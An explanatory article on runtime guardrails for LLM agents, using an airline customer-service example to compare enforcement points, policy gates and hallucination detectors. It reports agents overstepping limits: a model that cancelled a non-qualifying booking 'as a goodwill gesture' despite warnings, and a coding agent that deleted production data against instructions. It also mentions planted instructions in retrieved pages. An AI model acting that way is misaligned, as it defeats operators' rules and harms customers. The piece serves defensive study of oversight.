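# Runtime enforcement for generative and agentic AI: hallucination detection and policy guardrails

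## What runtime enforcement is and where the checks sit

Runtime enforcement means checking what an AI system writes, or is about to do, while the system is running, and intervening before a failing output or action takes effect. These systems run on large language models, which generate text a fragment at a time and can respond differently to the same request each time. Some only answer questions. Others are agents, in which the model works in a loop and at each step either writes to the user or issues a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as cancelling a booking or deleting a file. A guardrail is any check outside the main model that can block, change or escalate an input, an output or an action. Guardrails apply rules called policies. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) defines a policy as a set of requirements that a machine can enforce once someone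 has specified them. A privacy law becomes a policy only after someone has broken it down into such requirements.

Before anyone uses an agent, developers also train it, adjusting the model's parameters so that it tends to follow the rules, and test how often it does so on a sample of cases. Neither step guarantees that the agent will follow the rules in the next conversation. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), a language model attempted each of a set of airline customer-service tasks four times. It solved 73% of the tasks on an average try, but only 56% on all four tries.

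*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, separates verification, which reports a violation, from enforcement, which acts on it. It also sorts checks by when they happen. A check on the complete plan can reject it before any irreversible step, but an agent in conversation with a customer has no complete plan. A check after the task has ended helps auditors but is too late to prevent a violation. Runtime checks examine each action just before it executes, so they work when the agent plans as it goes, but they cannot take later steps into account. Zhang and colleagues cite older work in computer security showing that a monitor that can only refuse actions cannot force one. For example, after blocking the cancellation of the wrong booking, it cannot make the agent cancel the right one.

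### An airline's agent and the five enforcement points

A customer-service agent for an airline shows where the checks can go. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides a test environment for such an agent, with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of the agent's thirteen tools change the database, for instance by booking, cancelling or issuing a compensation certificate. A second language model plays the passenger. The airline's policy is written in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of every conversation.

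The software behind the tools checks some of the airline's rules. For example, it rejects a payment method that is missing from the passenger's profile. It leaves other rules to the agent. In τ²-bench, the successor environment that Zhang and colleagues used, the policy document includes two warnings that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. Those rules allow a cancellation only if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the passenger has insurance.

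Suppose a passenger who bought an economy ticket three days ago, without insurance, asks an AI agent whether she can cancel it for a refund. The agent looks up the reservation, reads the result and writes an answer that states the refund rule. She tells it to go ahead. The agent calls the cancellation tool, which changes the database, and then confirms the cancellation to her. The refund rule it stated may be false, and the policy forbids the cancellation. Software can intervene at five places in this process, called enforcement points.

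| Enforcement point | What a check there reads | What it could stop in the airline example |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The passenger's message, before the model receives it | An attempt to talk the agent out of its rules |
| Retrieved text | Help pages or policy passages on their way into the model's context | An outdated refund page, or a page with planted instructions |
| Tool call | The function's name and arguments, before the function runs | The cancellation of a booking that does not qualify |
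| Tool result | The data that the function returned, before the model receives it | Another passenger's personal details |
| Answer | The finished text, before the passenger reads it | A false refund rule |

Products divide the loop differently. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for attaching policies to agents, has eight interception points, including the start and end of a session and the moments before and after each model call. The check before a model call reads the whole context, so it covers retrieved text. Foundry, Microsoft's service for running models and agents, has four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation of a Python toolkit, lists three because it treats a tool call and its result as one. A product may not support every kind of check at each of its enforcement points. As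 of June 2026, Foundry could test whether source documents supported a plain model's answer, but it did not offer that test for agents, so the airline agent's refund rule would go unchecked.

A check also needs enough information to decide. A cancellation call contains little more than a reservation number, which doesn't show whether the booking is a day old or a month old. According to Microsoft, classifiers that screen text for dangerous content often have this problem because they receive an isolated passage, without the conversation history or the tool that is about to run. Its specification therefore has the host software pass along a snapshot, which can hold earlier tool calls, the user's role and any approvals. Zhang and colleagues had their check consult the current database before every change.

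The check then returns a verdict, usually allow, warn, block or review. (Microsoft's specification calls block "deny" and review "escalate".) Review holds the action until a person or a further policy decides, and OpenAI's developer guide recommends such a pause before side effects like cancellations. Some toolkits add verdicts that change the content. For example, a guardrail in Pydantic's toolkit can redact part of a text or have the model try again. Designers must also decide what happens when the check itself breaks down. A system that fails closed treats the breakdown as a refusal.

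Whether a check warns or blocks can matter a good deal. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 100 airline conversations with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The warning version stopped a forbidden database change on the first attempt and returned the relevant rule, but it allowed the identical call on a second attempt. The agent received 30 warnings and still made eight forbidden changes. In one conversation it told the passenger that the booking did not meet the cancellation policy and then cancelled it "as a goodwill gesture". The blocking version let no forbidden changes through.

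### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

A developer could write "never cancel a booking that does not qualify" into the system prompt. The model would usually comply, but nothing outside the model would intervene when it did not. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted production data despite clear instructions to change nothing. Microsoft adds that the model receives the instruction in the same stream of text as user messages, retrieved pages and tool results, some of which an attacker may have written.

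Prompts help. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline policy from the prompt of gpt-4o, a leading model in 2024, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. But a prompt does not limit how many failures can occur. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, the agent always had the full policy in its prompt, and Qwen3-235B still made 26 forbidden changes in 100 conversations when nothing checked its calls. It made none when a deterministic gate, a set of fixed rules in code, refused such calls. Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model of a later generation, made only seven in 200 conversations without a gate, so compliance varies widely between models, and a larger model does not always comply better.

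Zhang and colleagues found zero violations with the gate in place, but they counted violations using the same rules that the gate applies. The figure therefore shows only that no action that broke those rules got past the gate. In 35 of the 100 gated conversations, the agent still made at least one change that differed from the correct solution, such as booking the wrong flight.

According to Baracaldo, training a model on the policy works better than asking it to comply, because training makes violations rarer. No known method eliminates them, though, and she considers even a well-trained model to be one layer of protection that needs others.

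### False statements and forbidden actions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists incorrect information and policy violations among the typical failures of customer-service agents. These two failures need different checks. The first is usually called hallucination. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses the word for text that is coherent but lacks factual accuracy or verifiable evidence.

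Groundedness concerns only the second half of that definition, whether the documents or tool results that the model received support the statement. A grounded answer can still be false, for example if it repeats the airline's help page and the page is out of date. The model may also produce the right rule from its training when nothing it received supports that rule, in which case the answer is true but ungrounded.

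An agent can violate a policy without saying anything false, for example by correctly reading out another passenger's itinerary. The agent that cancelled a booking as a goodwill gesture had just accurately described the booking's status under the policy, so a detector of false statements would have had nothing to flag in that description.

Both kinds of error also reach the database. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed gpt-4o conversations in the retail counterpart to their airline environment. In 55% of the failures, the agent passed wrong arguments to a tool or gave the customer wrong information. In 25%, it made a wrong decision under the store's rules, and in most of the rest it left part of a request undone. Some of the wrong arguments were hallucinated. gpt-4o averaged 0.46 tool calls per task with an identifier that did not exist in the database.

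Those proportions are for a 2024 model, and the mix of errors still differs between models. In the ungated airline runs by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-235B made a wrong change in 54 of 100 conversations, and in 45 of those 54 at least one wrong change was something the task did not call for. Qwen3.6-35B made a wrong change in 57 of 200, usually through a permitted call with the wrong flight, payment method or passenger data. A rule about who may cancel catches many of Qwen3-235B's errors but very few of Qwen3.6-35B's.

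An airline refund dispute shows how a chatbot can misstate company policy. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of $1,630.36 and applied for the reduced rate within a week of the first purchase, but the airline refused.

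In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

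The airline's staff applied its refund policy and rejected the claim, but this did not prevent liability for the chatbot's earlier statement. Checking the chatbot's answer against the page it linked to could have caught the contradiction. It is unknown whether a language model wrote the reply. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the ruling, says it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

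### How to count a check's errors

A check can let a bad case through or flag a good one. A few counts from Zhang and colleagues illustrate the standard measures. They ran their rules over 80 recorded airline conversations by gpt-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model. In every task, the right outcome was to leave the database unchanged.

| | Rules flag the conversation | Rules let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
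| Agent changed the database (bad) | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Agent changed nothing (good) | 0 | 51 | 51 |
| Total | 21 | 59 | 80 |

The miss rate is the share of bad cases that the check lets through, here 8/29, or 28%. Many papers instead give recall, the share of bad cases that the check catches, here 21/29, or 72%. The false alarm rate is the share of good cases that the check flags, here 0/51, or 0%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 21/21, or 100%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, here 29/80, or 36%, which is far higher than an airline would expect among its ordinary customers. For a check that sometimes raises false alarms, precision falls as bad cases become rarer.

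The perfect false alarm rate on the 51 good conversations is weak evidence that the rules are accurate, because the rules examine only changes to the database and those conversations contain none. Over all 200 recorded conversations, the rules flagged 48, and 44 of those had ended with the database in the wrong state, a precision of 92%. The other four came from a single task whose official solution cancelled a booking that did not qualify for cancellation under the airline's policy. The benchmark counted these four as false alarms because its answer key was wrong.

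None of these measures shows whether the passenger got what she needed. A check that blocks everything, for example, has a miss rate of zero. Dantas and colleagues therefore treat the safe success rate as the main measure of enforcement. This is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly and without violating any policy.

Many hallucination detectors return a score instead of a verdict, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the check blocks. To compare detectors before anyone has made that choice, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half:

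AUROC = P(score of bad case > score of good case) + ½ P(equal scores)

If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.1, there are four ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Li and colleagues evaluate 16 detectors mainly by AUROC, which measures how well each one separates hallucinated answers from correct ones. They exclude noncommittal answers. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labels each answer by comparing it with reference answers, so its labeling errors also affect the scores. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the answers, so it does not change with the base rate of hallucinations. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still produce mostly false alarms at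 the threshold an airline would have to set.

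## Detecting hallucinations from disagreement among the model's own answers

An airline that wants to catch a false refund rule may have no reliable document to check it against. Several detectors therefore use only the model that wrote the answer. They assume that a model will give a high probability to a fact it has learned and repeat it when asked again, but will spread its probability over several answers when it hasn't learned the fact. Some detectors estimate that spread from a single answer, while others have the model answer the same question several times and compare the results.

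### Token probability and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A detector can flag answers that have a low average or contain one very improbable token.

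An answer can have a low probability just because the model could phrase it in many ways. "Your ticket is non-refundable" and "You can't get a refund on this fare" mean the same thing, but the probability is split between them. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), sequence probability reached an average AUROC of only 0.646 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

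Another method, P(True), has the model assess its own answer. The model first generates several answers, then takes them as input along with the answer under test and classifies that answer as "true" or "false". The score is the probability it assigns to "true".

A developer can also ask the model to state how confident it is. This takes almost no extra computation because the model gives the number with its answer, and it works with commercial models whose token probabilities the developer can't see. But the stated confidence is often too high. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found overconfidence across models, subjects and ways of asking. According to *Position* (2026), reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, can make the problem worse.

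Recent models differ a lot in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested them on a small private set of multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367. Two models beat the human tester, but newer models were not always better than older ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) is much more negative, citing tests of seven frontier models in which stated confidence was uninformative for all seven. It reports that the entropy of the token probabilities in a single answer separates right from wrong answers better.

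Both results could be true. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and always states 90% confidence gets a good Brier score. But its stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so a guardrail could not use it to decide which answers to block.

### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposed a detector that needs only the text of the model's answers. After giving the answer to be tested, the model answers the same prompt several more times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. In one version, a natural language inference (NLI) model compares the tested answer with each of the others, classifying whether one text entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the share of the extra answers that contradict the tested one.

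In its original test, on 238 GPT-3 passages mostly about people, SelfCheckGPT did better than the other detectors it was compared with. The best version replaced the NLI model with a prompted language model, and Manakul and colleagues called that version "quite computationally heavy".

Randomness can also cause false alarms. *SAC3* (2023) describes a question about a US senator that ChatGPT answered correctly when it always chose the most probable token. With more randomness, it gave several wrong answers. A consistency check would have flagged the correct answer because these contradicted it.

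### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a measure that counts differences in meaning but not in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a detector for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. The procedure has three steps.

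1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers, plus one with very little randomness, which they treated as the model's best answer and checked for correctness.
2. **Cluster.** Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as answers to a question about France's capital, though not on their own. The algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches. Either an NLI model or a general language model can judge entailment, and Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5.
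3. **Compute the entropy.** If p(c) is the probability of cluster c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over all clusters. The full version calculates p(c) from the token probabilities of the answers in the cluster, so it needs access to those probabilities, as does the implementation in the *OpenHalDet* benchmark. A discrete version uses the share of answers in each cluster instead and performed about as well.

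Suppose the airline's model is asked ten times whether the passenger who bought an economy ticket three days ago can cancel it for a refund. Six answers state that she cannot, three that she can within seven days of booking, and one that she can for a fee.

| Cluster | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Refund within seven days | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Refund for a fee | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
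| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

The score applies to the question, so it is 0.90 whether the airline sends the passenger the correct majority answer or the invented fee. SelfCheckGPT would score the two answers differently. If the NLI model classifies the three rules as mutually contradictory, four of the ten samples contradict the majority answer and nine contradict the invented fee, giving scores of 0.4 and 0.9.

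Clustering can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put them in separate clusters and the detector raised a false alarm.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

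The test omitted the passages that normally accompany some of these questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. An airline agent usually has the airline's policy in its prompt, so its errors may differ in kind from those in the test.

### Errors that the model repeats

Now suppose all ten answers wrongly promise a refund within seven days. They form one cluster with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would give the same score. SelfCheckGPT also returns 0, because no sample contradicts the answer. More samples wouldn't help if the model keeps repeating the error. A lower threshold wouldn't help either, because a check that blocked at zero entropy would block every answer.

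Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from what their method can detect. They mention models that learned a common misconception from their training data and models that make systematic reasoning errors. *SAC3* had also warned in 2023 that self-consistency checks miss answers that are consistently wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer one set of trivia questions and one set of science questions. Each model first answered every question once, always choosing the most probable token. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers, and they called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested how well detectors separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors.

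| Detector | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones. This sharp drop follows almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for having a single meaning. That selection also explains how the AUROC could fall below 0.5, because some correct answers varied a little and were scored as riskier than errors that did not vary at all.

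The results for the other two detectors are more informative because the definition doesn't force them to fail. A model could in principle repeat an error while giving it a low probability, or recognize the error when rereading its answer. Both detectors became clearly worse, though P(True) kept some signal.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Larger models therefore make fewer errors overall, but a consistency check misses a larger share of them.

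Combining signals from one model only partly helps. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds token probabilities to semantic entropy because each catches some errors that the other misses. Hallucinations that the model produces consistently and with high probability remain hard to identify. A second model may be more useful. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

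### Fabrications later in a long answer

A model generates each token of a long answer based on everything it has already written, including any fact it has invented. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied whether one fabrication leads to another and whether semantic entropy detects the later ones. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long answers to open-ended prompts. Anthropic's Claude, with web search, split the answers into claims and labeled each one as supported or unsupported.

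A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3-8B's next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% of the time after a supported one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%. Qwen3-8B fabricated less often than the smallest model, but when it did, the fabrication was a stronger sign that the next claim would be unsupported too.

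Chakrabarti then computed semantic entropy for individual unsupported claims. An NLI model compared each claim with 25 other answers the same Qwen model had given to the same prompt, and classified each answer as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neutral. The score was the entropy over those three groups, which is at most ln 3, or about 1.10.

For the smallest model, mean entropy fell from 0.365 on the first fabrication in a run to 0.264 on the fabrications that directly followed. For the largest, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The drop was 28% to 34% across the four models. A threshold that catches most first fabrications would therefore miss more of the later ones, which were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858).

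Chakrabarti attributes this to the model committing to the claim it has started. The entropy of its next-token probabilities jumps at the first unsupported claim, then halves within one token. Its disagreement with a larger Qwen3 model takes about three to five tokens to halve. After the first few words of an invented fact, the model is fluent and confident again, even though it is now building on a false claim.

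The entropy scores are only indirect evidence that the first fabrication made the model more certain of the next, because the 25 comparison answers were fresh responses to the prompt and did not start from the fabricated text. An answer that never mentions a claim also presumably counts as neutral, and 25 such answers would give an entropy of zero. Follow-on claims could therefore score lower simply because they concern details that the other answers leave out.

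The comparison also covers only unsupported claims, so it yields no AUROC or miss rate. Chakrabarti presents it as a test of the mechanism rather than a contest between detectors. No human checked Claude's labels.

Farquhar and colleagues had used a different method for long answers, which avoids the problem of samples that don't mention a claim. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, and their software split these into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions to which the claim would be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The detector then computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. The detector had a higher AUROC than P(True) and than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. GPT-4 answered each question separately, so the rest of the biography was less likely to influence its answers.

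### How the detectors do in 2026 tests

Some tests in 2026 gave results close to the original ones. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, semantic entropy averaged 0.826 on TriviaQA and was also the best single method on biomedical questions, though every method did much worse on a harder medical set. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports scores between 0.665 and 0.831 on five question sets, but these are for Falcon-7B, one of the old models from the *Nature* study.

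*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower scores. Semantic entropy scored 0.595, versions of SelfCheckGPT about 0.58 and token entropy 0.544. The test used one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on 7,617 questions from seven benchmarks. All the authors work at LLM Lens, and the paper presents their own detector, a trained classifier that combines 31 signals and scored 0.812.

Both the low scores and the high one are open to doubt. Bera and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, was similar enough to a reference answer's embedding. They acknowledge that this method can misjudge subtle factual errors.

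They also pooled benchmarks on which the model's hallucination rate ranged from 27% to 85%. A classifier can do well on such a mixture partly by learning to identify the type of question. When they trained and tested their detector on each benchmark separately, it scored between 0.54 and 0.75, always below the pooled score, although the smaller training sets may explain some of the drop.

These methods still struggle on some benchmarks. The detector was close to chance on yes/no questions, where few different answers are possible, and did little better on a set that includes unanswerable questions. Bera and colleagues report that Mistral consistently made up answers to the unanswerable questions and showed no uncertainty, which is the kind of error these methods miss.

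*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested two smaller models that a developer might run on a laptop or phone, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, both compressed to 4-bit precision. Each model was sampled five times on each of 200 TriviaQA questions.

| Detector | AUROC, Llama-3.2-3B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Word overlap between answers | 0.836 | 0.873 |
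| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

Semantic entropy came last on Llama and first on Qwen, but Mittal and Mittal have too little data to establish this reversal or their conclusion from it, that a detector's ranking on one model does not carry over to another. Llama answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly and Qwen only five, so the 95% interval for semantic entropy on Llama runs from 0.499 to 0.859. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that more elaborate detectors are better, since counting shared words among the five samples, with no NLI model, did about as well.

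On a second benchmark, TruthfulQA, all four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59, which is near chance. Mittal and Mittal attribute these scores to the automatic labeling, which marked about 60% of the answers as correct, while published results for models of this size are below 30%. The TruthfulQA scores are therefore not good evidence against semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that semantic entropy gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones on four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Having the model evaluate its own answer reached an AUROC of 0.688, and a simple measure of agreement among five answers reached 0.638. A developer could reverse the semantic entropy score, but only after testing it on labeled examples from the same model.

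Bera and colleagues, Mittal and Mittal, and Cherif all ran their tests on models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Their results are a reason for caution with small models but provide little evidence of how well these detectors work on leading models.

### What the extra answers cost

With ten samples, the model generates eleven answers for every one that the passenger reads. Clustering the samples takes 18 entailment judgments if they all agree (nine comparisons, each in both directions) and up to 90 if they all differ. Other designs range from five samples, in the audit by Mittal and Mittal, to BEACON's 28 to 30 passes through the model per question. Bera and colleagues also tested a version with five calls, which scored 0.780.

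A server can generate the samples in parallel, so the delay can grow more slowly than the cost. But the check can't finish until the slowest sample is complete and the entailment judgments are done. A service that normally displays text as the model writes it would have to hold the answer back until then, or show the passenger a refund rule that it might have to withdraw a few seconds later.

The check requires more generations for long answers and agents. The GPT-4 biographies contained about seven claims each, so asking just one question per claim and generating three new answers to each question would add about 21 generations per paragraph. An airline agent that calls its model eight times in a conversation would need 88 generations if the check took ten extra samples per call.

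A signal from a single answer sometimes works as well as comparing several. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand et al., 2026) compared ways of predicting whether Qwen3-4B could solve a mathematics problem. It scored each method by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for both possible outcomes and is 1 for a perfect predictor. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy over five answers scored 0.75, so generating four more answers improved the score by at most 0.02.

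On trivia questions, the extra samples did help. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, semantic entropy scored 0.826, compared with 0.646 for sequence probability and 0.745 for a probe trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activations in a single pass.

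## Reading hallucination from the model's internal activations

Consistency checks need several extra answers and still miss errors that the model repeats. A probe is a small classifier that works from a single answer by reading the numbers the model computes internally while writing it. It relies on those numbers being different when the model recalls a fact than when it makes one up. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) cites some evidence for this. Earlier work found patterns in the numbers that correspond to whether the model knows a given person or place, and that influence whether it answers a question or declines.

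### From a hidden state to a score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a hidden state, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers that the following layers use to predict the next token. A linear probe takes the hidden state h from one layer, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

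score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 3 and 1, and training had set the weights to 0.8 and −0.4 and the constant to −1. The sum would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, and the score σ(1) would be about 0.73.

The model already computes the hidden state, so the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token to the billions the model performs. The probe doesn't change the model's weights, so the answer stays the same. Each token's score is ready as soon as the token is, so if the airline's agent begins to write "within seven days", the software can score "seven" and stop the answer before the sentence is finished.

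### Where the labels come from

The weights come from training on text with the hallucinated tokens marked. Obeso and colleagues had five open models write long answers to prompts about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, such as names, dates, quantities and citations, and labeled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two groups as hallucinated and gave each token in an entity that entity's label. They chose entities over whole claims because an entity has clear boundaries in the text, while a detector of false claims has to wait for the end of the sentence.

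A wrong entity can contain mostly correct tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Training therefore starts by comparing the probe's score for every token with that token's label, then gradually shifts to comparing only the highest score in each entity with the entity's label. By the end, the probe is trained to give a high score to at least one token of a hallucinated entity and low scores to all tokens of a supported one.

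Labeling one answer took about 45 seconds and cost about $0.70. The labels are also noisy. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a second check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unaltered entities. The test labels came from the same process, so the probes' scores partly measure agreement with Claude. Relabeling 224 test answers with the larger Claude Opus 4 changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, but two models from one developer may well make some of the same mistakes.

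### Results on long answers

Obeso and colleagues tested two Llama models most thoroughly and repeated the main experiment on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, with recall measured at a 10% false alarm rate.

| Test set | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, linear probe | Recall, semantic entropy | Recall, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
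| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 39% | 65% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 26% | 65% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 55% | 86% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 40% | 69% |

The probe does best in every comparison, but the one on long answers is a bit unfair to semantic entropy. To adapt semantic entropy to long answers, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before each entity, had the model continue from there ten times, and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. Every continuation therefore builds on the text already written, including any earlier fabrication that makes a later one seem natural. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by asking separate questions about each claim, but Obeso and colleagues did not test that version. On LongFact, the adapted version had about the same AUROC as the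 entropy of the token probabilities, which needs no extra samples, but higher recall (39% against 30%).

The TriviaQA scores probably overstate how well all the detectors perform. Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, which excluded borderline cases.

At 65% recall, the probe misses about a third of the hallucinated entities. At the same threshold, an answer with 20 correct names and dates would get two false flags on average. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for production use.

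Also training LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers, raised the AUROC on LongFact to 0.90 and recall to 72%. But adapters change what the model writes. With Llama-3.1-8B, an LLM judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's only 34% of the time in the configuration behind the main results. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities raised this to 53% and lowered AUROC only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.890. This makes the version with the stronger penalty the better choice for developers.

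Obeso and colleagues also let such a probe interrupt Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Whenever a token scored above 0.5, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with "I don't know" or something similar. Their percentages work out as follows for every 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With the probe | 10 | 9 | 81 |

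The probe removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, but few airlines would want an agent that declines 81% of questions. SimpleQA is unusually hard for this model, so the probe should remove a smaller share of right answers on questions the model mostly gets right.

### Training on short answers

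Most earlier probes were trained on trivia answers, which are much easier to label than long answers because each has one fact to check against a known answer. Obeso and colleagues tested whether trivia data is good enough by training linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on one kind of answer and testing them on the other.

Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on trivia when both were tested on trivia. When both were tested on long answers, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower, and adding more short examples did not narrow the gap. A high score on trivia questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on an agent that writes paragraphs.

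Changing the subject reduced the probe's performance less. Its training data contained no HealthBench questions or mathematics, yet it did as well on HealthBench's medical answers as on LongFact, and nearly as well on worked mathematical solutions. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probe, though trained to find invented names and dates, may have learned a broader signal of correctness.

The labeling budget can be fairly small. For the three additional models, linear probes reached 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact with 2,000 labeled answers per model, which cost about $1,400 at $0.70 per answer. A probe for one model can also be trained on another model's answers. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as on Mistral's own.

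### Semantic entropy probes

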